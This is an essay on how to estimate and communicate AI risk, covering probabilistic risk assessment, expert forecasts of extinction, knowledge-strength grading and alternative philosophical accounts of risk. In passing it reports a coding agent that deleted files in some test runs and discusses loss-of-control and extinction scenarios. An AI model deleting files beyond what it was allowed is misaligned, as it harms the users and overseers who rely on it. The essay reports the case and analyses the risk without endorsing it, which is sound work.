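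Regulators set numerical goals anyway. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident. About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the goal came to roughly one death per two million neighbours a year. Japan's regulator chose a similar figure in 2003, one in a million. In aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025).

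Nobody can watch a plane for 114,000 years, but engineers can still apply the limit because they can divide a plane into parts that fail often enough to count and that behave much the same from year to year. If two independent control systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. For reactors, Kaplan and Garrick describe how to estimate the frequency of a turbine shutdown by combining general engineering knowledge, the records of similar plants and the record of the plant itself.

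Even with such data, the calculation covers only the scenarios that analysts have listed and taken seriously. In 2011 a tsunami rose over the Fukushima plant's defences and caused meltdowns in three reactors.

### Estimating the harm from AI

AI has no comparable record. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without causing a catastrophe, but a 50% yearly chance of catastrophe would still leave a 6% chance of four years without one. Companies also keep replacing the models, so the record of old models is weak evidence about new ones.

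Most AI companies test what their models can do and add safeguards when a model passes a set level of capability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability is only a source of risk. A test score is therefore only one input to a risk model, which lays out the steps from hazard to harm and estimates how likely and how severe each outcome is.

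Murray and colleagues, most of whom work with Touzet at the research organisation SaferAI, have developed a way to build such models. For cyberattacks, they multiply estimates of four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. They do this once assuming that attackers make little or no use of AI, and again assuming that attackers use it.

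Suppose that without AI, 50 criminal gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of gangs to 60, the attempts per gang to 30, the success rate to 3% and the damage per success to $1.2 million, the expected damage more than triples to $64.8 million a year, even though no input grows by more than half.

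Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimated the damage without AI from case studies and data on known attackers, and had an expert review each risk model. They had much less data on the effect of AI, so they asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate, for one kind of attack, how each quantity would change if AI could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. To get more estimates, they also had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

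The experts gave a best guess and a range for each quantity. A computer then drew one value from each range, combined them, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible yearly damage. This technique is called Monte Carlo simulation. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 increased the estimated damage. All four quantities contributed to the increases, and none was the main cause across the scenarios.

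The human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. They also disagreed more as the hacking problems got harder, so the estimates are weakest for the most capable AI. The language models' probabilities were similar to the human experts', but their numbers for the other quantities were often much lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. They published the figures so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when one expert calls an effect "significant" and another calls it "moderate".

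Cybercrime is one of the easier risks to estimate, because it is common and its victims can state their losses in money. Murray and colleagues also intend the method for biological weapons and loss of control, but not for harms that spread gradually through society, such as job market disruption.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes using probability bands instead of exact probabilities for AI systems in general. An assessor might place a scenario between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and would have to record the evidence and assumptions behind that choice. Bands better reflect how little the assessor knows, but the range widens quickly when they are multiplied. If three steps each have a band whose top is ten times its bottom, the highest possible product is 1,000 times the lowest.

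Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why engineers' methods don't transfer easily to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. An AI system, unlike a pump, may also find a way of reaching its goal that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) had already suggested that event trees and fault trees may be too simple on their own, because AI catastrophes would also depend on politics and economics.

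Touzet and colleagues looked at five safety-critical industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them use probabilities but also require firm guarantees against certain events. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees because they don't understand their models well enough.

### A chain of conditional probabilities

For one-off events, analysts often multiply probabilities along a single path. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest three steps: a dangerous capability exists, someone misuses it, and the misuse causes harm. Suppose an expert is considering whether AI will help someone start a pandemic in the next ten years, and gives these answers:

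- There is a 50% chance that an AI system able to help design a pandemic virus will exist.
- If it exists, there is a 40% chance that someone will try to use it for that.
- If someone tries, there is a 10% chance that they will succeed.

The probability of the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%.

Each probability after the first must assume that the earlier steps have happened. If the expert asks how likely it is that someone will try to start a pandemic with such a system, without assuming that the system exists, the answer is 20%, which already includes the 50% chance that the system never exists. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 would count that chance twice and give 1%.

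The 2% covers only this path. Someone might also release a virus by accident, or an AI system might act without being asked, so the total probability of an AI-caused pandemic could be higher.

The chain's main advantage over a bare 2% is that other people can dispute its individual steps. A biologist who thinks that only one attempt in a thousand would succeed gets 0.02%, and both sides can see that they disagree only about the last step. A government can see that if laboratories halved the chance of success by checking every order for synthetic DNA, the total would fall to 1%.

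### When the inputs are uncertain

The expert's 10% for the last step may be an average. For example, the expert might see a 90% chance that making a virus is very hard, so that 1% of attempts would succeed, and a 10% chance that AI makes it easy, so that 91% would. The weighted average is 10%. But the probability of the whole chain is then either 0.2% or 18.2%, depending on which is true. Its mean is still 2%, but its median is 0.2%.

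Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) is an early example of how this can affect an estimate of AI risk. Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in the subject about six steps that could lead from the invention of human-level AI to an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer to each question at random, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or more.

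The essay gives 1.6% as its best estimate of the risk. This is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results, found by multiplying them together and taking the 5,000th root. It is a different kind of average, not a correction of the 18.7%. The ordinary mean of the results stays at about 18.7% when the computer draws the answers independently.

The ordinary mean measures the chance of a catastrophe. Imagine 10,000 planets, half with a 0.1% risk and half with a 30% risk. The geometric mean of the two risks is 1.7%, but about 1,505 of the planets, or 15%, will suffer a catastrophe. Someone who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should put their own risk at 15%. Bates accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and puts more weight on the finding that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Even if the mean is much higher, that finding makes research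 into which kind of world we live in very valuable.

The simulation also assumes that the answers to different questions are unrelated, and Bates acknowledges that the method fails if they aren't. Suppose a catastrophe takes two steps, and each is 90% likely if AI is hard to control and 10% likely if it is easy. If the two cases are equally probable, the chance of catastrophe is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%. Drawing the probability of each step separately would give a mean of 25%. A simulation that mixes the answers of pessimists and optimists can create many low-risk scenarios that none of them believes in.

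### The case against using extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to these estimates more fundamentally. They argue that governments must be able to justify restrictions to the people those restrictions burden, and that no one can justify a probability of extinction from AI. They consider three possible justifications for such a probability.

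The first method is to count past cases, but human extinction from AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as one, neither of which shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The second way is to calculate the answer from a tested theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones occur and how much damage they would do. There is no such theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

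Forecasters must then rely on their own judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found much the same speculation that anyone else might offer.

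They argue that a forecaster's record on other questions is a poor guide to whom to trust about rare events, because errors about such events barely change scores. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from zero to one, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

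Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. Researchers could therefore test whether people exaggerate small probabilities in general. But they couldn't test anyone on extinction, and skill at predicting rare floods or bankruptcies may not carry over to predicting extinction.

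Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They admit that the estimates could also be too low for other reasons, but they find those reasons less persuasive and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI.

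### How forecasters reply

Hickman (2024), who was working for the forecasting website Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She points out that people who refuse to give probabilities still make predictions, only in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. A commenter on their essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

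The two critics do use numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. The critics remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies that their own limit for an optimist is around 0.015%.

Hickman also argues that probabilities show what would change someone's mind. She imagines one person who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and the second sees an 80% chance. So if such an attack happened, the first would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand, and the second would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

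Her example contains a mistake, which helps her case because nobody could have found it if the first person had said "very unlikely" instead of giving a number. If there is a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand, the risk today must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The first person's estimate of one in a million is therefore at least ten times too low to fit their other beliefs.

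She also defends forecasts of events without a clear reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that a crowd can make sense of conflicting news, but it is only one success, and the outcome was known within months. Forecasters could also look to earlier cases of armies massing on borders, which gave them more to go on than they have with AI.

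Hickman's best suggestion for estimating extinction risk is to pay less attention to the final number and more to the events that would come before extinction. People who are repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI progress give others reason to doubt their long-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute partly followed this approach in its 2026 survey, which asked for separate estimates under slow and rapid progress. By 2030 it should be fairly clear which scenario was closer to the truth, although the extinction estimates will remain untested.

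Narayanan and Kapoor also support some forecasting. In their 2024 essay, they favor predictions of AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record, and ask governments to choose policies that would help across a range of risk estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were taking seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and were planning regular tests to give early warning of it. They want governments to put much more effort into society's ability to withstand harm from AI, which would be useful whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.01%.

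Both sides now want to watch for early signs, but they still disagree about what a government may do before any appear. A government may act too late if it waits for evidence that would convince every reasonable person, but acting on a forecaster's 10% estimate may impose large costs because of a guess.

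## How to judge the knowledge behind a risk estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any probability of extinction is based on too little knowledge for governments to act on it. Supporters of the knowledge-based conception of risk share this concern, but they still want assessors to report the probability, together with the knowledge behind it, so that users can see how far to rely on it. The leading advocate of this conception is Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger in Norway, who takes many of his examples from offshore oil platforms.

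### Consequences, uncertainty and knowledge

*Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O’Sullivan and Mace, 2024) opens with Kaplan's account of a committee that the Society for Risk Analysis set up, as one of its first acts, to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and advised authors to choose their own definitions and explain them clearly.

A later committee, led by Aven, got further by separating what risk is from how people measure it. Its glossary for the Society for Risk Analysis (2018) gives seven general definitions of risk, including "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence". It separately lists ways to measure or describe risk, such as the expected number of deaths and Kaplan and Garrick's triplets. According to the glossary, none of these is risk itself, and which one is suitable depends on the situation. For example, an expected number of deaths is informative about road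 accidents in a large country, but much less so about an event that can happen only once.

Aven's own description is on the second list too. In his view, as Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, explain, risk is the consequences of an activity (C) combined with the uncertainty about what they will be (U). Nobody can write C down in advance, so an analyst has to describe the risk using three other things:

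- **C′**, the consequences the analyst chooses to consider, such as the number of deaths.
- **Q**, a measure of the uncertainty about them, usually a probability.
- **K**, the background knowledge behind C′ and Q, including data, models and assumptions.

In Hubinger's estimate, C′ is the death of all humans because of AI within a decade, and Q is "more than 10%". K, which a headline usually has no room for, includes what he knows about Anthropic's models and what he assumes about how quickly AI will improve itself.

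### Why a probability is not the risk itself

In *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, Aven lists the idea that probabilities can express risk among the myths of his field. Flage and colleagues argue against the idea by elimination. If risk consists of probability and consequences, the probability must be either a frequency or a degree of belief. It can't always be a frequency, because events that happen only once don't have one. But if it is a degree of belief, the risk depends on who does the assessment. A company could then lower its AI's risk by replacing a worried assessor with a calm one, without changing the AI. They conclude that risk involves uncertainty, and that probability is only a tool for expressing that uncertainty.

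A probabilist could reply that risk is the probability that the available evidence supports, regardless of who assesses it. This works if the evidence supports a single number. The evidence about AI and extinction probably does not, since well-informed people give such different estimates.

The same probability can rest on very different knowledge. One estimate of 5% may come from reliable models, plentiful data and experts who agree, and another from bold assumptions and hardly any data. Flage and colleagues accept that this may not matter when the assessor also makes the decision, because the assessor knows what the estimate is based on. But usually experts assess the risk and someone else, such as a government minister, makes the decision, and a minister who hears only "5%" can't tell how strong the knowledge behind it is.

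### Strong, moderate and weak knowledge

In 2009, Flage and Aven, in *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, proposed four criteria for grading the uncertainty behind an estimate as minor, moderate or significant. Flage and colleagues later used the same criteria to grade the knowledge instead:

| Criterion | Strong knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|
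| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable |
| Experts | Broad agreement | Lack of agreement |
| Understanding | Good, with models that predict accurately enough | Poor, with no models or models that predict badly |

Knowledge is strong if it meets all four conditions in the middle column, weak if it meets any condition in the last column, and moderate otherwise.

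An analyst could apply the criteria to an estimate of how many workers an explosion on an oil platform would kill. The analyst may assume that the average number of people are nearby when it happens, which is a simplification because the real number varies a lot during the day. Two sources of data on gas leaks may lead to very different predictions, so at least one of them is unreliable for this platform. Experts may disagree about which to use. The analyst may also have only a crude model of how gas spreads after a leak, which is a gap in understanding.

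The criteria for data and understanding can give different results, especially for AI. A company may have records of millions of chatbot conversations and still not know why the chatbot sometimes gives dangerous answers.

Flage and Aven also ask how sensitive the result is to each doubtful input. Sensitivity is significant if a fairly small change in the input would alter the conclusion, and minor if only an unrealistically large change would. A crude model of how gas spreads matters little if the platform would be safe however it spread. Flage and colleagues suggest testing assumptions one at a time. An analyst who has assumed that leaking gas ignites at once, for instance, can work out how many people would die if it ignited after 30 seconds, and how likely such a delay is. The assumptions to investigate first are those with weak support and a large effect on the result.

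### Grading an extinction estimate

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a useful test of the criteria:

- **Assumptions.** He expects the danger to come from superintelligence that emerges when AI systems build better ones. AI already helps to build AI, but going from there to human extinction requires further assumptions about how capable the later systems will be, what they will do and whether people can stop them.
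- **Data.** There is no record of how superintelligent AI behaves. Tests of current models are relevant, but they are tests of different systems.
- **Experts.** AI experts disagree widely about the chance of extinction, as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament showed.
- **Understanding.** *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people dispute both how an AI catastrophe would unfold and the values of the key quantities.

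The knowledge is therefore weak, and the lack of data alone would have made it so. This doesn't mean that Hubinger reasoned badly. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, stress that the grade doesn't measure the quality of an assessment. Someone who works carefully with poor data and acknowledges its limits may produce a better assessment than someone who has good data but hides their assumptions.

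The estimate is probably also sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within the decade, and that the chance of extinction is 19% if it arrives and 1% if it doesn't. The total chance of extinction is then 10%. Changing the chance of superintelligence to 20% lowers the total to 4.6%, and changing it to 80% raises the total to 15.4%.

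An alternative to grading is to replace the single probability with a range. People who accept the 19% and the 1% but disagree about when superintelligence will arrive can agree that the overall probability lies between 1% and 19%. Flage and colleagues recommend a range when it can be derived from the evidence in this way. Otherwise they prefer a single number with a description of the knowledge behind it, because an expert who finds it arbitrary to choose one number will find it no easier to choose the two ends of a range.

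The estimate for the coding agent that deleted files in 30 of 10,000 test runs would get a much better grade, as long as people use the agent much as the testers did. But the grades don't distinguish well among less certain estimates. Murray and colleagues had real attacks to learn from when they estimated the damage from cybercrime, but their experts disagreed widely about several of the numbers, so a strict reading of the criteria would give their knowledge the same low grade as Hubinger's. Flage and Aven intend the criteria only as a guideline. Assessors can reduce this problem by reporting a judgement on each criterion as well as the overall grade.

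AI researchers often leave out even simple information about uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies that tested hiring software for bias, and found that only one of 21 common measures could express uncertainty as a probability. Three-quarters of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary. Wilson and colleagues propose a standard "report card" for AI risks that would include this information.

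### Two assessors who both say 5%

A simple calculation shows what a grade can add to a probability. Suppose a bank is considering letting an AI agent run its payment system. Farah and Greta both estimate a 5% chance of a serious security breach in the first month. Farah has studied 100 months of similar agents working at similar banks, and there was a breach in five of those months. Greta has read a product description and a few news stories.

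Neither Farah nor Greta knows the agent's true breach rate, which is the share of months that would have a breach if it worked for a very long time. Each therefore spreads her belief over all possible rates, from 0% to 100%. Statisticians often describe such a spread with a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers. The first works like a count of observed months with a breach, and the second like a count of those without one. Farah's curve is Beta(5, 95), and Greta's is Beta(0.5, 9.5), as if she had seen half a breach in ten months. The probability of a breach next month is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 5% for both women.

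But the curves look very different. Farah's is a fairly narrow hump, and she is 90% sure that the rate is between 2% and 9%. Greta's is highest near zero and has a long tail. She thinks the rate is more likely than not to be below 2.5%, but her 90% range runs from 0.02% to 19%.

The bank tries the agent for a month, and there is a breach. Farah adds one bad month to her count, so her probability for the next month becomes 6/101, or about 5.9%. Greta does the same and gets 1.5/11, or about 13.6%. The breach raises Farah's estimate only slightly but nearly triples Greta's. A month without a breach would have lowered both estimates slightly, to about 4.95% for Farah and 4.5% for Greta.

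Flage and colleagues use the same formula to compare an ordinary coin with a process that nobody knows anything about. Most people would give the coin a 50% chance of heads, and might also give each of the unknown process's two possible results a 50% chance. Ten heads in a row would hardly change what they expect of the coin, but ten identical results from the unknown process would change what they expect of it a lot.

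### The Bayesian objection

Strict Bayesians object that a probability already includes all of a person's uncertainty. If Greta allowed for her ignorance when she chose 5%, also calling her knowledge weak counts that ignorance twice. The online essay *Risk and uncertainty* argues that probabilities range from well-founded to flimsy, with no sharp line between known and unknown ones. Even a die that looks fair may be slightly worn, and a new virus resembles earlier ones in some ways. A flimsy probability is still better than none. The essay quotes Dominic Roser, who compares people who ignore such probabilities to a pilot with poor eyesight who shuts her eyes.

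The objection is right about a single decision that doesn't affect later ones. Suppose the agent would save the bank $600,000 a month and a breach would cost $10 million. The expected cost of a breach in the first month is 5% of $10 million, or $500,000. If the bank wants the highest expected profit, it should use the agent for that month whether it relies on Farah or Greta.

After a breach, however, the two estimates lead to different decisions. Farah's expected cost rises to about $594,000, which is still less than the saving, so a bank that relies on her keeps the agent. Greta's rises to about $1.36 million, so a bank that relies on her switches it off. A one-month trial might therefore be worth paying for if the bank has only Greta's estimate, but it can't change the decision if the bank has Farah's. The bank can't tell from the 5% figure alone whether a trial could change its decision.

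Their forecasts for longer periods differ too. Before the trial, Farah should put the chance of at least one breach in ten months at 39%, and Greta should put it at 31%. Both expect an average of 0.5 breaches over that period, but Greta thinks it more likely that the agent is either very safe or very dangerous, so in her forecast, if there is one breach, there are more likely to be several.

A Bayesian can accept all of this, because both beta distributions consist of probabilities. The example shows only that *one* probability isn't enough. Flage and colleagues go further and argue that no set of numbers can express all the uncertainty, because every calculation depends on some knowledge taken for granted. Farah's curve, for instance, depends on the assumption that the new agent resembles the old ones. If it works in a completely different way, she should be much less confident, but her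 curve doesn't show this. She could widen the curve to allow for the possibility, but first she would have to notice her assumption, and going through the criteria is one way to do that.

A similar test applies to estimates of human extinction, even though nobody can run repeated trials of it. People who admit that their knowledge is weak should be ready to change their estimates a lot when relevant evidence arrives, such as a sudden acceleration in AI research or a reliable new method for controlling AI. If their estimates never change, they are treating their knowledge as stronger than they say it is.

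### When nobody can list what might happen

Farah and Greta at least agree on what a breach is. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) uses the term "severe uncertainty" for situations in which people can't give meaningful probabilities and may not even be able to anticipate all the outcomes. Its main example is general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, which can do many tasks nobody designed them for.

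These systems are so flexible that the hazard, the exposure and the vulnerability are all hard to assess. Developers who don't know what people will use a system for can't list every way it might fail or help a criminal. They also don't know whom it might harm, because people keep finding new uses for it. Without knowing the harms and the victims, they can't judge how vulnerable the victims are. The problem is smaller for a program that follows explicit rules in a controlled setting. Staff of the Norwegian safety regulator see the same difficulty in the oil industry, where Aven's approach has long been in use. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025) write in *Risk Management and Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence in a High Hazard Industry* that knowledge of AI's possible consequences is limited, and that AI brings more uncertainties than other technologies.

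Some severe uncertainty is temporary. Zanotti and colleagues point out that anyone could have foreseen criminals using chatbots to write malicious software, but that it isn't clear how anyone could have estimated the probability of this before millions of people had access to chatbots. Murray and colleagues have since published estimates for several kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, and although their knowledge may be weak, they know which events they are estimating.

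An event that nobody has thought of is harder to deal with, because there is nothing to estimate. Kaplan and Garrick's category for "other" accidents helps with reactors, which have a long operating record, but it doesn't work well for advanced AI, whose history is too short.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to make the list of possible events longer. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They want to move as many events as possible out of the last group by repeating three steps:

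1. Writers invent detailed scenarios of catastrophes.
2. Insurance underwriters, whose normal job is to decide what to charge for insurance, estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do.
3. Decision-makers combine the results into summary figures.

Carpenter and colleagues take their model from American terrorism insurance. The law requires insurers to estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. A 2024 exercise describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. It specifies 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and the speed and direction of the wind. The insurers had to estimate the property damage, the cost of interrupted business and the medical bills of workers in the area.

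To combine the results, Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance model in which events occur at random and each causes a random amount of damage. The average yearly damage from one kind of event is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average damage. Suppose that AI-assisted attacks of familiar kinds cost a country $1 billion a year. A writer then describes an AI agent that disables the national payment network, and the underwriters judge that this would happen once a century and cost $200 billion. That adds $2 billion a year, raising the total to $3 billion. The new estimate includes an attack that does not appear in past losses, but it still omits anything that nobody has imagined.

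Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that, under certain assumptions about cost, their process of writing and assessing scenarios produces more complete and better-calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone. In the model, it helps to keep the writers and underwriters independent, to study several kinds of risk in parallel, and to write scenarios that explain what causes a disaster and what might limit it. They think the process could also reduce exaggerated fears, because a fear has to become a specific story before anyone can estimate its probability. They acknowledge that it can't remove the deepest uncertainty.

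The proposal is most convincing as a way of finding scenarios. Estimating their probability is harder, and the terrorism exercise doesn't show that insurers can do it, because it estimated only what a bomb would cost if it exploded. Even the cost would be difficult to estimate for many AI disasters. Insurers know a good deal about the buildings in Atlanta, but Carpenter and colleagues themselves ask what a biological weapon designed with the help of AI would look like. The underwriters would therefore often be working with weak knowledge, and they should say so in their estimates.

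Detailed scenarios can also seem more probable than they are. Every detail makes a scenario less probable, but a good story makes it easier to imagine, and psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the probability of things they can easily imagine. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart may stop writers from overrating their own ideas, but the underwriters still have to read the story, which may sway them too. It would be safer to ask the underwriters how probable the whole class of events is, such as any attack that disables the payment network.

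### Accounts of risk that do without probability

Some philosophers think probability is the wrong thing to measure. Duncan Pritchard asks us to imagine two bombs hidden in a city. The first will explode if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. The second will explode if the weakest horse in a famous race wins by a huge distance, a poor football team beats one of the best by ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish during her next speech. Pritchard stipulates that each bomb has a 1 in 14 million chance of exploding. He considers the first far riskier, because only a few balls have to fall in a certain way for it to go off.

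He therefore favours a *modal* account, on which the risk of an event depends on how little the world would have to change for it to happen. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) introduces a *normic* account, on which risk depends on how abnormal the event would be, given the evidence. An event is abnormal in this sense if it would need a special explanation. A car failing to start needs one, but a particular set of lottery numbers being drawn doesn't, however improbable it was.

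Ebert and colleagues asked 105 people in the UK about the two bombs. If they had to live near one of them, 55 would choose the second bomb and 17 the first, while 33 had no preference. But when asked which bomb had the higher *risk* of exploding, 61 judged the risks to be equal, 34 chose the first and 10 the second. Most people's judgements of risk therefore matched the probabilities, though their preferences often didn't.

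The 34 who agreed with Pritchard may have doubted that the second bomb's chance of exploding was as high as 1 in 14 million, rather than thinking about how easily the bombs could explode. Ebert and colleagues doubted it too, and asked a bookmaker for odds on a similar football result, which were 5,000 to 1. If all three events were about that unlikely and independent, the chance of an explosion would be about 1 in 125 billion.

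The modal and normic accounts justify the common practice of judging an overall risk to be low because each risk within it is low. Suppose an AI company finds that each of 100 ways its model could cause a disaster is a low risk, and concludes that the risk of a disaster is low. The modal and normic accounts support this conclusion because they treat the risk of the whole list as only as high as the risk of the worst item. The conclusion is wrong on the probabilist account, since if each has a 1% chance and they are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 63%. Ebert and colleagues find similar reasoning in criminal trials, where the prosecution must prove each element of a crime separately, and among regulators who disregard every risk below a small threshold. They take this as a reason to consider other accounts of risk, but admit that these practices may need reform. Because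 AI could do harm in many different ways, it would be reckless not to combine the probabilities.

The modal account has a serious problem of its own. Suppose a householder is about to drill into the wall of an old house and wonders whether it contains asbestos. On this account, if the wall does contain asbestos, the risk is as high as it can be, because nothing in the world would have to change for the asbestos to be there. The householder therefore can't judge the risk to be low without already judging that there is no asbestos. O'Sullivan and Mace report Pritchard's reply that a reasonable assessment of a risk can differ from the actual risk. They answer that this doesn't make the modal account any more useful for assessing risks, which is what the householder needs to do.

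The normic account avoids this problem because abnormal things sometimes happen, but it is not sensitive enough to probability. If a third bomb depended on six lottery numbers between 1 and 99, its chance of exploding would be about one in a billion, yet its explosion would be no more abnormal than that of the bomb tied to the ordinary lottery. On this account, the two bombs would be equally risky, though the one tied to the ordinary lottery is about 70 times as likely to explode. Ebert and colleagues conclude that no single account is enough, and suggest that the everyday idea of risk combines a probabilistic notion with a normic one. If so, a person who dismisses a 10% chance of extinction as science fiction may be judging how strange the event would be rather than how probable it is.

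*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that neither alternative should guide decisions, partly because both require people to rank possibilities by how close or how normal they are, which can be harder than estimating a probability. Another reason is that new technologies sometimes transform the world, and the modal account treats any such transformation as a low risk by definition because it would make the world very different. That would settle the debate about extinction from AI without any evidence about AI.

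The paper's other main argument concerns severity. Suppose two technologies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The first would kill 1,000 people in a familiar way, and the second would kill 1,100 through a bizarre chain of events. If the strangeness makes the second the smaller risk, a government that always chooses the smaller risk will choose the second technology. Over many such choices, it will cause 10% more deaths. A defender of this view of risk could reply that 100 extra deaths matter more than strangeness, but the problem will return for some other pair of technologies unless even one extra death always matters more than any amount of strangeness.

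### What a grade leaves undecided

The knowledge-based conception avoids these problems because it keeps probabilities, but it makes decisions harder in another way. Suppose a regulator can deal with only one of two equally severe dangers. The first has a probability of 2%, based on strong knowledge, and the second has a probability of 1%, based on weak knowledge. The regulator should choose the first if it goes by expected harm. But the weak grade means that the second could turn out to be much more or much less likely than 1%. The regulator can't tell from the grade whether to put the second danger first, or how high its probability would have to be to justify doing so.

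People can therefore accept the same grade and draw opposite conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor think the knowledge behind extinction estimates is too weak to justify restricting AI companies, but someone else could say it is too weak to justify letting the companies continue. Better grading wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about who should have to prove their case.

Flage and Aven leave the final decision to the decision-maker's "overall review and judgement", but they conclude that a measure can reduce risk by reducing uncertainty, even if the calculated probability hardly changes. A regulator who follows them could count research into how AI models work as a safety measure in its own right. Wilson and colleagues think a grade can help people decide whether to go ahead, change their plans or collect more data first.

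More data would help the bank that relies on Greta, because it can try the agent for a month and survive a breach. More data helps less if the trial itself could cause the catastrophe, or if the results would arrive too late. The decision-maker then needs a rule for acting on weak knowledge, such as a precautionary rule, and has to choose it on grounds other than the data.

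## How to take account of who defines the risk

Data also can't decide which harms an assessor should look for. Someone has to choose whether a study of AI will count deaths, lost jobs or wrongful arrests, and people who would have chosen differently may reject the result however strong the knowledge behind it. Social scientists have studied such disputes since the 1970s, mostly with nuclear power and pollution in mind, and many have concluded that risk is "socially constructed". They may mean any of three things:

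- People judge how risky something is by more than its probability and its death toll.
- Societies select which dangers to worry about, and don't simply pick the largest.
- Risk doesn't exist apart from human judgements about it.

The claim that risk doesn't exist apart from our judgements is by far the strongest of the three. Someone can accept the other two and still think that every danger has an objective size, which people may misjudge or ignore.

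### What people count when they judge a risk

The evidence that people judge risks by more than probability comes mainly from psychology. Paul Slovic's *The Psychology of risk* describes a type of study that he and other psychologists began in the 1970s. Participants rate a varied list of hazards for how risky each is now and how risky it should be allowed to be. They also rate each hazard on other characteristics, such as whether people face it by choice, whether they can control it and how well they understand it. The researchers then look for the characteristics that best predict the risk ratings.

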